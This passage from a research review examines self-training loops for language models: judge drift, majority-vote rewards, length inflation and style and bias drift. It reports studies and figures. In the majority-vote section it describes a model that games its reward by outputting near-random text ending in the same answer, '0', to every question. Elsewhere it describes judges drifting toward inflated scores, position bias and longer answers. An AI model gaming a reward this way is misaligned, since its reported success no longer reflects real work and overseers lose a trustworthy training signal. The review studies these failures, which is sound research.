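Accuracy followed a similar pattern. With Qwen3-4B, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1% in round three to 42.9% in round five, almost back to the pretrained model's 42.6%. *R-Diverse* reached 52.6% in round five. It reached 49.6% without the memory of earlier rounds, and 50.5% with word-based comparisons instead of program-based ones. In the 15-round comparison, the same method peaked in round eight and then declined. The program-based measure would also be hard to apply to household advice, because there is no program for deciding whether two questions about stains call for the same kind of help.

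Varied questions can also be poorly matched to what the model needs to learn. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic data improved some skills that were already strong, such as solving problems about money, but made weak ones, such as algebra, weaker. Raising the sampling temperature made the wording more varied but did not reliably produce more useful questions.

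Luo and colleagues instead estimate which skills the model lacks, generate questions about them, and select those on which the model gives several plausible but conflicting answers. On four reasoning benchmarks, this raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.5% for SELF-INSTRUCT and 71.9% for human data. A strong outside model labelled the answers, and each round started again from the same base model, so these gains did not come purely from self-training.

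### Tracing tasks to their ancestors

Few loops record which seed example led to which later question. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, kept such records for 15 rounds. They began with 639 tasks for AI agents that type commands into a terminal. The tasks came from a collection based on records of real terminal use. In each round, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made existing tasks harder by extending the reference solution and then updating the instructions and tests to match. Tasks whose solutions passed the tests could be used to make new tasks in the next round. The process produced 37,484 tasks.

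The original 639 tasks were parents only in round one, so their influence on round 15 passed through the text of the tasks generated in between. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not retrained between rounds, so this tests how far the seed's influence carries through generated text rather than through a model's weights.

Li and colleagues limited how much any one lineage could grow. They aimed to carry 1,000 tasks into each new round, with no more than four descended from the same original task and no more than 160 from one category. The program relaxed these limits in steps if too few tasks met them.

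The mix of domains stayed fairly stable. The original tasks covered 19 domains, including databases, security and file handling, but some were much more common than others, so the mix was about as varied as an even spread over 11.2 domains. By round 15 that figure was 11.1. No domain ever made up as much as a quarter of the tasks.

However, Li and colleagues counted each task under its ancestor's domain. If every descendant of a database task had become an exercise in reading error logs, the database share would not have changed. The stable mix therefore shows that lineages from many domains survived, but not that the tasks still covered those domains. The caps also helped keep the mix stable.

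Other figures show considerable narrowing. Of the 639 original tasks, 363 had descendants in round one and 218 had descendants in round 15, which is 60% of the round-one ancestors and 34% of the original seed. The later tasks were spread quite evenly among the remaining ancestors. No ancestor accounted for more than 0.77% of round 15, and an equal share would have been 0.46%. But the tasks grew more alike. The median similarity between a task and its closest neighbour in the same round, based on shared words and code, rose from 0.22 to 0.46.

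One lineage began with a task to compare two pairs of data files and save the differences in three formats. After fifteen rounds, the task still required reports of differences between files, but the agent also had to repair the configuration and the data, write diagnostic reports and pass a set of tests. The reference solution had grown from 10 lines to 347. The original task clearly determined the subject, but its 10 lines could make up at most 3% of the final solution.

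Lineages may have stayed on their subjects partly because the prompts instructed DeepSeek-V4-Pro to keep the original task recognisable and preserve its main workflow. The prompts also called for every task to include stages for inspecting files, carrying out the work and validating the result, which may explain why tasks from different lineages came to resemble one another.

Ancestry records can show which seed examples still have descendants and whether a few of them dominate, but not how much of a descendant's content came from its ancestor or whether a different ancestor would have led to much the same task. The records are most informative when each task has a single parent. In SELF-INSTRUCT, each prompt contained eight examples. If all eight were generated tasks with eight parents of their own, a task could have up to 512 ancestors after three generations, far more than the 175 tasks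 in the seed. Almost every new task could then descend from most of the seed, whether or not any particular seed task had made a difference.

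## What happens to the human standard in the model's own judge

Human seed data contains both a set of subjects and the raters' standard for which answers are better. If the model's judge started to rate different answers higher as the model changed, that standard could be lost even while the model still wrote about the same subjects.

### From rankings to judging examples

Yuan and colleagues used the human rankings to filter machine-written evaluations. Suppose raters ranked three answers about candle wax as A, then B, then C. The model's evaluations become judging examples if it scores the answers 5, 3 and 2, which matches the raters' order, but not if it scores them 3, 5 and 2, which puts B first.

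The filter checks only whether a machine-written evaluation ranks the answers in the same order as people did, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 would pass as well. An evaluation can also pass with bad reasons. If raters preferred A because it was correct, but A was also the longest, an evaluation that ranked A first and praised its thoroughness could pass. A random ordering of three answers matches the human one a sixth of the time, so the judge probably learned from some evaluations that passed by luck.

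### The judge's written instructions

People also wrote the judge's prompt, which sets out how to award five points. An answer earns one point for relevance, another for covering much of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth point requires a direct, comprehensive and well-organised answer from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth requires expert knowledge and no extraneous material. The same prompt supplies this part of the human standard in every round, although it comes from the researchers rather than the seed's raters.

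The wording of the judging prompt had a large effect. Yuan and colleagues gave an older prompt to a model trained only on demonstrations. This prompt describes five levels of quality, and the judge chooses one. The model ordered 26.6% of pairs as people had, compared with 65.1% under the additive prompt. Both prompts cover much the same qualities, but the additive one splits the decision into smaller steps. The difference of 38.5 percentage points is larger than any gain from the judging examples or later rounds.

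The prompt and the rankings can also conflict. Raters might rank the terse volunteer's two-sentence answer first, but under the prompt it would not earn the fourth point because it doesn't read like an assistant's answer.

### Two rounds of agreement with people

Yuan and colleagues set aside 541 ranked responses from Open Assistant to test the judge. The first column below is for the model trained only on demonstrations. $M_1$ was also trained on the judging examples. $M_2$ then had one round of training on self-generated pairs, and $M_3$ had two.

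| Measure | Demonstrations only | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order as the human ranking | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers with a score of 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Instructions whose whole ranking matched | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The judging examples raised pairwise agreement by 13.6 points. Agreement kept rising over the next two rounds, even though the model was not trained on any more of these examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because the model was getting better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. If so, the later gains are not evidence that the seed's influence grew.

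The judge looks weaker on the other two measures. Each instruction had 2.85 responses on average, so a response picked at random would be the top-ranked one about 35% of the time. Responses that the judge gave a perfect score were top-ranked only somewhat more often, 43.2% of the time. Perfect scores matter most to the loop because the highest-scoring answer becomes the winner. The drop from 44.3% to 43.2% is tiny, at most six responses if the number of perfect scores stayed the same.

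$M_3$'s judgments matched the whole human ranking only 14.3% of the time, while random orderings without ties would match at least 22% of the time, given the average number of responses. The most likely explanation is that the judge often gave tied scores, which prevent a whole ranking from matching and which the pairwise figure may leave out.

The test set has only about 190 instructions, so the pairwise figures have a sampling error of around two points, and the rise from 78.7% to 81.7% could partly be chance. But a large fall would have shown up, so the raters' standard did not fade quickly on answers of this kind.

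The held-out responses are a problem because they came from the same volunteers and raters as the seed, while $M_2$ was judging its own output, which had already begun to look different. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge comes to agree less with people because the cases it sees have changed. Such a judge could still score perfectly on old human answers.

A small human evaluation by Yuan and colleagues offers some reassurance that the judge was still steering the model towards answers people liked. They compared answers from each round with those of the model trained only on demonstrations, using 50 instructions and three raters for each pair of answers. The raters, who did not know which model had written which answer, favoured the later models by a growing margin. However, the raters were the paper's own authors, and they compared finished models without checking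 the judge's individual choices.

### A loop without judging examples

The run without the judging examples, in which scores clustered at 4, produced 14% as many usable pairs as the main run in the first round and 6% as many in the second. Practising on its own answers therefore didn't teach the judge to spread out its scores.

At first, the judging examples barely changed how well the model answered. In a direct comparison, the model trained with them won 30.5% of the time, the model trained without them won 30.9%, and the rest were ties. Their effect on the answers appeared only after the judge had chosen training pairs, so inspecting the first model's answers alone would have missed this part of the seed's influence.

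The judging examples taught the model to use the scoring format and the full range of scores, and they also taught it which answers people ranked higher. A run with the same evaluations but scrambled human rankings would separate these effects, but Yuan and colleagues did not include one.

### Training the judge as well

The loop described so far trains the model to answer, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added direct training for the judge. The same model answers, scores the answers, and acts as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own evaluations and picks the more accurate one.

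Wu and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and trained it on the earlier loop's judging examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and evaluated every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the meta-judge compared evaluations of the answer whose scores varied most. The best and worst evaluations formed one preference pair, and the best and worst answers formed another. They trained the model on both kinds of pair in the first two rounds and only on the answer pairs in the last two.

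The table shows agreement with human rankings on 190 held-out Open Assistant prompts, with a tie counting as half. Both loops include a control on answer length.

| Model | Self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| After the judging examples | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Training initially lowered the judge's agreement with people, then raised it to a peak in round two, but by round four it was back where it started. The sampling error is again about two points, so only the rise from 57.7% to 66.6% clearly exceeds it. Over the same four rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.5% to 39.4%, so large benchmark gains don't require a judge that agrees with people more than it did at the start.

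The judging examples had little effect here, raising agreement only from 62.8% to 63.2%. The same human rankings raised it by 13.6 points in the 70-billion-parameter model. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already learned from a lot of preference data, and Wu and colleagues used a learning rate about a hundredth of the earlier one.

Wu and colleagues attribute the later decline to the growing difference between the model's answers and the human answers in the test. The conference version, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, gives the same figures but omits both that explanation and the remark that the improvement did not last.

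Another of their tests showed the opposite trend. The judge ranked answers written by the starting model, and GPT-4 then checked its top and bottom choices. Agreement between the judge and GPT-4 rose from 61.6% in round two to 64.5% in round four. The judge may have moved away from human taste and towards machine taste, or it may have become better at judging machine-written answers and worse at judging human-written ones. The two tests can't show which explanation is right because they differ in both the rater and the answers.

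The meta-judge developed biases of its own. When two evaluations gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in round one and 98% in round two. Training on those choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7. When the scores were equal, the rate at which the meta-judge chose whichever evaluation came first rose from 48% to 88%. Wu and colleagues report that this position bias prevented further improvement in round three.

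Higher scores alone don't change which answer wins, but they leave less room to separate good answers from better ones. The judge partly made up for this by starting to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the text of the human prompt had not changed and still called for whole points.

### Ten rounds without human rankings

Chu and colleagues trained a judge for much longer, through at least ten rounds, and avoided labels that came from the judge's own scores. Their loop has a Challenger and a Solver, as R-Zero does. For one kind of training pair, they assume that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. For the other, the Challenger splits a task into parts and combines the Solver's answers to them, and they assume that the result is better than the Solver's answer to the whole task at once.

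These rules keep the judge from simply repeating its own mistakes, but they also replace human rankings with a guess about which procedure gives better answers. The guess is reasonable for a hard problem, but a question about a squeaky hinge doesn't need to be split into four subtasks, and the combined answer would probably be longer than the volunteer's. The judge began as a reward model built from human preferences, and each round moved it further towards these rules. Continued improvement over ten rounds shows that the training signal stayed useful, but it doesn't show that the judge still follows the original preferences.

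### Comparing each judge with the previous one

A safeguard that takes fewer resources is to check whether models from consecutive rounds rank the same answers the same way. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) used the amount of agreement to set how strongly the model trained on each round's preferences.

In the experiments, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were too weak to judge responses by following written instructions. Instead, a response scores well if the current model makes it more probable than the initial model did. The first judge in the loop is the initial model after fine-tuning on about 3,400 human examples, without any rankings, so its standard is whatever those examples made more likely.

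For each prompt, the current model and the previous one both rank five responses. Let $C$ be the share of response pairs that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The new loss for a preference pair is

$$
C\,\ell(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\ell(y_l,y_w)
$$

where $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss with $y_w$ as the winner, and the second term swaps winner and loser. Five responses make ten pairs. If the models agree on eight of them for the typical prompt, $C$ is 0.8, and the loss is lowest when the trained model favours the winner with a probability of 80%. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing that probability towards 100%. If $C$ were 0.5, the pair would teach the model no preference at all.

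Wang and colleagues describe the method as concentrating on the pairs that both models rank consistently. But $C$ in their algorithm is a single average for the whole round, so the method makes the model more cautious overall and gives a doubtful pair the same weight as a clear one.

It worked well on Llama 3. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks with known answers.

| Rounds of self-training | Plain loop | With the consistency term |
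|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

The plain loop's judge ranked pairs inconsistently from one round to the next. After one round of self-training, the new model agreed with its predecessor on only 39% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, and after two rounds on 46%. With the consistency term, agreement was 73% and then 92%. A judge that reverses most of its rankings each round can't retain much of what it learned from the seed data.

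A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. None of the methods ranked more than about 70% of test pairs correctly, and on Llama 2, a weaker model, the consistency term mostly prevented damage. Llama 2's accuracy went from 49.4% to 50.5% in two rounds with the term, compared with 40.1% for the plain loop and 59.4% for a loop with an outside reward model and access to correct answers.

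### When the majority answer is the standard

Some self-training loops in mathematics use no learned human standard. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Answers that matched it earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. The model was trained on these rewards by reinforcement learning, with a new majority vote for each batch of 16 problems. People had written the problems, but the training did not use their solutions.

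At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. Accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled, and on two of the three training sets it peaked as high as it did for a model trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems (DAPO), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, around halfway through a single pass, and then collapsed, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving.

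The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues looked at the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. The loop rewards attempts that match the majority answer, so this behaviour earns the maximum reward. A model whose attempts match the majority 60% of the time averages 0.6, while a model that answers every question with "0" averages 1.

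*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves part of this result. Under a majority reward, the probability of the answer that starts out likeliest converges to 1, whether or not it is right. The collapse on DAPO went further, because the model dropped even correct answers it had initially favoured for a single answer it could give to every question.

The model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions in this way. In both, the model's working reached the right result, 68.4 grams of sugar in one case, but its final answer was 0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly found that models performed about as well on other tasks after such a collapse as before it. A model can therefore keep what it learned from people but stop showing it because the standard no longer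 rewards it.

Researchers have tried several repairs. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), one method also requires agreement between related questions, and another intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The reward in both still depends on the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that they could avoid the collapse by using outside information, the true answers to 1% of DAPO (about 174 problems), to decide when to stop training.

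They also tried a fixed standard, in which the starting model voted once on every problem and training used those stored answers throughout. Accuracy was similar to that with fresh votes, and training was much more stable. Many stored answers must have been wrong, but they differed from problem to problem, so a model that answered "0" to everything would have received very little reward.

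## Why answers grow longer and leave the seed's style

Self-training loops make answers longer much more often than they produce a model that answers "0" to everything. In the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, the average length of answers to the AlpacaEval questions was 1,092 for $M_1$, 1,552 for $M_2$ and 2,552 for $M_3$, so two rounds of training on self-generated pairs made answers 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues give no unit, but Wu and colleagues count lengths on the same benchmark in characters. If Yuan's figures are also in characters, the average answer grew from roughly 180 words to 425, at about six characters per word.

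The questions didn't need answers that long. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how long the answer to each of the 805 test questions should be, and for 96% of them the estimate was one paragraph or less. Length also makes the model's progress harder to measure. Yuan and colleagues didn't correct their reported win rates for length, and they acknowledge that longer answers may have contributed to the rise.

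### How a slight preference compounds

Suppose a model's answers average 1,000 characters. For each instruction, it writes two equally good answers, one 20% longer than its average and one 20% shorter. A judge chooses the longer answer 60% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose it half the time.

If the next model simply copied the winners, answers would grow slowly, because the winners average 0.6 × 1,200 + 0.4 × 800 = 1,040 characters. DPO, however, trains on the contrast between winner and loser. Its loss on these pairs is lowest when the longer answer's score exceeds the shorter one's by ln(0.6/0.4). Each score is $\beta$ times a change in log-probability, so training multiplies the odds of a long answer against a short one by

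$$
\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}
$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, this is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that started with even odds would write the longer answer 98% of the time, and its average answer length would rise to 1,193 characters. If its answers still vary by 20% around the new average, the next round lengthens them by the same proportion.

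| Round | Copying the winners, 60% preference | DPO, 55% preference | DPO, 60% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,040 | 1,153 | 1,193 |
| 2 | 1,082 | 1,328 | 1,424 |
| 3 | 1,125 | 1,531 | 1,699 |
| 4 | 1,170 | 1,765 | 2,027 |

Even if the judge picks the longer answer only 55% of the time, answers still grow 76% longer over four rounds. Real training usually stops well short of the lowest possible loss, and growth would slow if answers became more uniform in length. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, answer length grew 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. The second round also had nearly twice as many training pairs, which may explain the faster growth.

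The way a loop scores answers can itself favor longer ones. DICE, the loop of Chen and colleagues, scores a response by how much more probable training has made it, summed over its tokens. If training made every token 1% more probable, a 400-token answer would score twice as high as a 200-token one. In DICE's first round, before any correction, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers.

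Chen and colleagues suggest that length bias probably comes from human raters who favour longer answers. But in UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used to train their starting models, preferred and rejected answers had almost the same average length. The preference for longer answers was therefore much stronger in the pairs the loop generated than in that training data.

A seed can still influence a model after its answers have grown longer. Suppose one volunteer's seed produces a model that averages 300 characters per answer, another's produces one that averages 900, and both loops lengthen answers by 20% per round. After four rounds the models average 622 and 1,866 characters. Neither still writes like its volunteer, but one model's answers are still three times as long as the other's. If the judge instead gave its highest scores to answers of 2,000 characters, both loops would move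 towards that length and the difference would disappear. Telling these cases apart requires lengths from more than one loop.

### Growth with a fixed judge, or none

Answers can grow longer even when the judge stays the same. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, through three rounds of DPO. They used a separate, fixed reward model, Starling-RM-34B, which had learned from GPT-4's rankings. The first round used existing responses from the reward model's training dataset, and in later rounds the current model wrote two responses to each prompt.

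They compared a plain loop with one that penalises length from the second round on. The penalty adds a term to the DPO loss for each pair:

$$
-\ln\sigma\bigl(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\bigr)
$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the extra term is 2, so the loss is already fairly low at the start of the round and the pair changes the model little. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the term is −2 and such a pair has about seven times as much effect.

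| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1, no penalty yet | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 3, plain loop | About 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

GPT-4, the opponent in these comparisons, wrote answers averaging about 2,000 characters. The plain loop has the higher raw win rate, but correcting for length lowers it by 12 points and puts the loop with the penalty ahead. Liu and colleagues say the plain loop's longest answers contain meaningless repetition. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, a single round of DPO scored 22.1%, higher than either loop after three rounds (18.1% without the penalty and 20.7% with it).

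A biased judge is enough to make a model's text grow longer, but some models write more even when nothing judges their output. *Break Step* (2026) trained eight models on text they had generated themselves, without selecting any of it for quality. Five of them stayed coherent for three rounds with fresh random sampling in each, and their continuations grew longer in every run.

### Repairs

Wu and colleagues changed how their loop chooses pairs. They treat all answers with scores near the top as equally good and take the shortest as the winner, then take the longest of those near the bottom as the loser. An answer counts as near the top if its score is at least

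$$
(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}
$$

where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for that instruction and $\rho$ sets the width of the band. In the squeaky-hinge example, the seven-step list scored 4.5, the volunteer-like two-sentence answer 3.5 and the worst answer 1. With $\rho$ at 0.3, the threshold is 3.45, so the two-sentence answer qualifies and becomes the winner. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the threshold is 4.15 and the list wins as before.

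With this rule, answers stayed close to 2,000 characters for four rounds, both in Meta-Rewarding and in the self-rewarding loop that Wu and colleagues ran for comparison. Their evidence that the rule was necessary is weaker, because they switched it off only in the fourth round. The average then rose from 1,967 to 2,063 characters in one loop and from 2,064 to 2,212 in the other, increases of 5% and 7%. Yuan and colleagues' answers had grown by at least 42% per round. The difference may be due to Wu and colleagues' starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already wrote about 1,900 characters per answer.

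In DICE, Chen and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ times an answer's length from its score. They search for the $\alpha$ that makes winning and losing answers equally long on average, which reduced the gap in average length from 1,031 characters to −21. The table shows one round of DICE on Zephyr 7B, with and without some of the original preference pairs mixed into the training data.

| Length penalty | Original pairs in the data | Average length | Length-controlled win rate |
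|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2,570 | 13.3% |
| Balanced | None | 2,109 | 18.9% |
| Twice as strong | None | 876 | 14.4% |
| None | Half | 2,600 | 15.9% |
| Balanced | Half | 1,848 | 19.0% |
| Twice as strong | Half | 1,185 | 14.9% |

Without a penalty, answers were as long when half the pairs came from the original dataset as when none did. Reusing old preferences therefore didn't stop the growth, even though they had almost no length bias. Reusing them did make answers shorter when combined with the balanced penalty.

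None of these repairs is designed to match the length of the human demonstrations. Liu and colleagues let answers grow by half in the first round before applying their penalty to hold them there, because leading models on the benchmark averaged around 2,000 characters. Chen and colleagues' balanced pairs remove the average pressure on length but don't set a target. A model trained on a brief seed might therefore keep giving brief answers under their method, but they tested it on models that had already learned from a large machine-generated dataset.

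### What happened to the seed's style

A volunteer's style includes tone, layout and choice of words as well as length. Yuan and colleagues plotted the seed demonstrations and the first set of self-generated examples on a two-dimensional map that places examples with similar embeddings close together. The two sets overlapped well for both instructions and responses.

The overlap is little evidence about later rounds, because the plotted responses came from $M_1$, which had been trained on the seed but not yet on its own output. Yuan and colleagues did not plot the responses of $M_2$, which were already 42% longer than $M_1$'s on the benchmark. Embeddings also depend heavily on subject matter, so a two-sentence answer and a seven-step list about the same hinge could appear close together on such a plot.

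The judge's prompt rewards a change in the model's style, since it reserves the fourth point for answers that read as an AI assistant's. The older five-level prompt that Yuan and colleagues tried shows most clearly what such a rule discourages. Under it, a complete and helpful answer gets only 3 out of 5 if it contains personal experience or opinion, or reads like a blog post, so a volunteer's answer would lose marks for including "this worked on my grandmother's tablecloth."

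The rule may matter less for this seed, because Open Assistant's volunteers were themselves writing as an assistant. Running the loop with the fourth point reworded would show how much that point changed the style, but Yuan and colleagues didn't try this.

Scores on several standard tests also fell after the first model.

| Test | Llama 2 70B | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.4 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
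| ARC-Easy | 80.2 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 50.7 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 49.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 82.8 | 82.9 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 25.3 | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 68.9 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
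| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 60.2 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 58.4 |

Part of the decline could come from a change of style rather than a loss of knowledge. ARC, HellaSwag, SIQA, PIQA and OpenBookQA don't require the model to write anything; its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. A model that has learned to open with a greeting and a numbered list may assign less probability to a bare phrase, even if it has learned which option is right. The steady MMLU score fits this explanation, but the slight rise on OpenBookQA does not, because OpenBookQA is scored the same way as ARC.

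Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that their prompts, modelled on Open Assistant, are largely unrelated to these tests. The drops in score also vary between loops. In Liu and colleagues' loop with the length penalty, ARC-Challenge rose from 66.3% to 69.1%, while GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 65.8%.

### Self-generated text or simply more training

$M_3$ trained for longer than $M_1$ and on different data, and extra training can change a model whatever the data. When Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr for two more rounds on only the original preference pairs, its length-controlled win rate fell from 12.7% to 5.0%. To attribute a change to self-generated data, researchers need to compare the model with one that has had the same amount of training on human text.

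Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, made this comparison over five rounds with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In each round, one copy of the model trained on about five million tokens that its predecessor had generated. The other copy trained on the same number of tokens from a new slice of the Pile, with the same settings.

They measured each copy's perplexity on held-out real text. A perplexity of 23 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely ones. After five rounds, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity was 2.13 times its control's, and the self-trained Gemma's was 1.46 times its control's. Pythia's control also got worse, from 23.2 to roughly 30, so self-training doesn't explain the whole rise in the self-trained copy. That copy's perplexity rose to about 2.8 times its starting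 value, which is a factor of 1.3 from continued training multiplied by 2.1 from the change of data.

Gupte and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which describe it as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. A dictionary made for the original Gemma still fitted the self-trained version well at layer 5, less well at layer 12 and badly at layer 19, compared with the control. Updating the dictionary removed nearly all the mismatch. In Pythia, the information needed for tasks such as identifying a person's profession was still present but spread over more features.

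This is evidence of reorganisation more than of erasure, so a seed's style may remain in the model after it stops appearing in the answers. But the evidence comes from ordinary text with no instructions, judge or preference pairs, and from one training run per line. The control also received new human text in every round. A control trained repeatedly on its original seed would match a seeded loop more closely.

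### Changes in the text and changes in the weights

A model can inherit a change from its predecessor through the generated text or through the weights. Guo and colleagues restarted every round from the same checkpoint so that changes could pass only through the text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) compares this design with continuing from the latest model.

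The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then on biographies it generated. In one version of the experiment, the model continued from the first 30 tokens of a human biography, and in the other it wrote a new biography after seeing three human examples. The paper says in one place that restarts begin from the human-trained checkpoint and in another that they begin from a newly initialised base model. Restarting from the base model would discard whatever the weights had learned from the human biographies.

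Proskurina and colleagues measured bias by asking each model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one. The gap in the table is the typical difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies within a profession, calculated as a root mean square.

| Model | Gap, in percentage points | Profession accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10.3 | 83.4% | 44.4% |
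| Trained on human biographies | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
| Human openings, continued for five rounds | 19.4 | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Human openings, restarted each round | 17.9 | 78.0% | 39.1% |
| Human examples, continued for five rounds | 13.5 | 71.7% | 24.6% |
| Human examples, restarted each round | 18.9 | 81.8% | 37.3% |

The gap widened in both restarted loops, so generated text can carry a bias forward even when changes in the weights don't accumulate. MMLU scores fell further in both continued loops, which suggests that general damage builds up in the weights.

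The continued loop with human examples seems to have ended with hardly more bias than it started with, probably because the model collapsed. Its MMLU score was 24.6%, about what guessing among four options would give. A model that guessed every time would have almost no bias gap, and this model's gap shrank from 18.8 points in round two as it became worse at recognising professions altogether.

The accuracy gap between men and women changed erratically for individual professions. In the continued loop with human openings, the model went from being 9 points less accurate on male nurses than on female nurses to 43 points less accurate. In the restarted version, that gap was 49 points in round four and 12 in round five. The overall gap is more reliable, though it also rose and fell between rounds.

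In the version with 30-token openings, people had written about 48% of the text in the average training biography, but the gap still grew. Including human text in every round therefore does not guarantee that a model keeps the associations it had after its first training on human text. Meanwhile, perplexity on the continued model's own training data fell from 16.1 to 10.6 because generated text is easier to predict, so the falling training loss would have looked like progress.

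The distinction between text and weights also applies to loops that start from a seed. Yuan and colleagues trained $M_3$ from $M_2$, so the longer, more assistant-like style could have passed through both the judged pairs and the weights. Restarting from $M_1$ would show how much of it passes through the pairs alone. The effect sizes from the biography experiments are unlikely to carry over, since DPO on judged pairs differs greatly from continued pretraining. Restarting doesn't always change the result, either. For StableLM-2-1.6B, *Break Step* found the same perplexity and variety of phrases after three rounds whether training restarted or continued.

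### Few direct measurements of style

Few studies have measured style over successive rounds, and none of those described here compares an assistant's answers with the demonstrations in its seed. The most detailed, *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026), trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on its own output for eleven generations. It tracked 17 linguistic features chosen in advance, from single-word markers to constructions that link clauses, such as the subjunctive.

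Surface markers became more common and deeper syntax less common. Across five models, the speed of a feature's decline correlated more strongly with its syntactic depth (0.54) than with its rarity (0.23). This goes against the usual explanation that self-training mainly removes whatever is rare. But the 85 data points behind these correlations come from measuring the same 17 features in each model, so they are not fully independent. If the pattern held for assistants, a volunteer's "if I were you, I'd oil it" would be more likely to disappear than a "however".

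The evidence from released assistants is indirect. Cadei and Internò (2025) found in *The Narcissus Hypothesis* that personality-test answers became more socially desirable across 31 models released between 2020 and 2025, but those models differ in many ways besides the number of self-training rounds.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) illustrates why a model's drift from human language is hard to measure directly. It studies this drift in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. No one has a complete description of human language to compare the reasoning with, so the study measures how well other models can follow it. This is a sensible substitute, but another model can easily follow a text that sounds nothing like the people who wrote the seed.

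When a loop starts from a human seed, developers can check for style drift more simply, by comparing the models' answers with the original writing. Yuan and colleagues had 3,200 demonstrations and three models to compare with them. They could have measured sentence lengths and counted lists, greetings and first-person remarks in each model's answers to held-out seed instructions. This would have shown whether the style moved away from the volunteers', and how much of the move came after $M_1$.

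## What keeping human data in the loop changes

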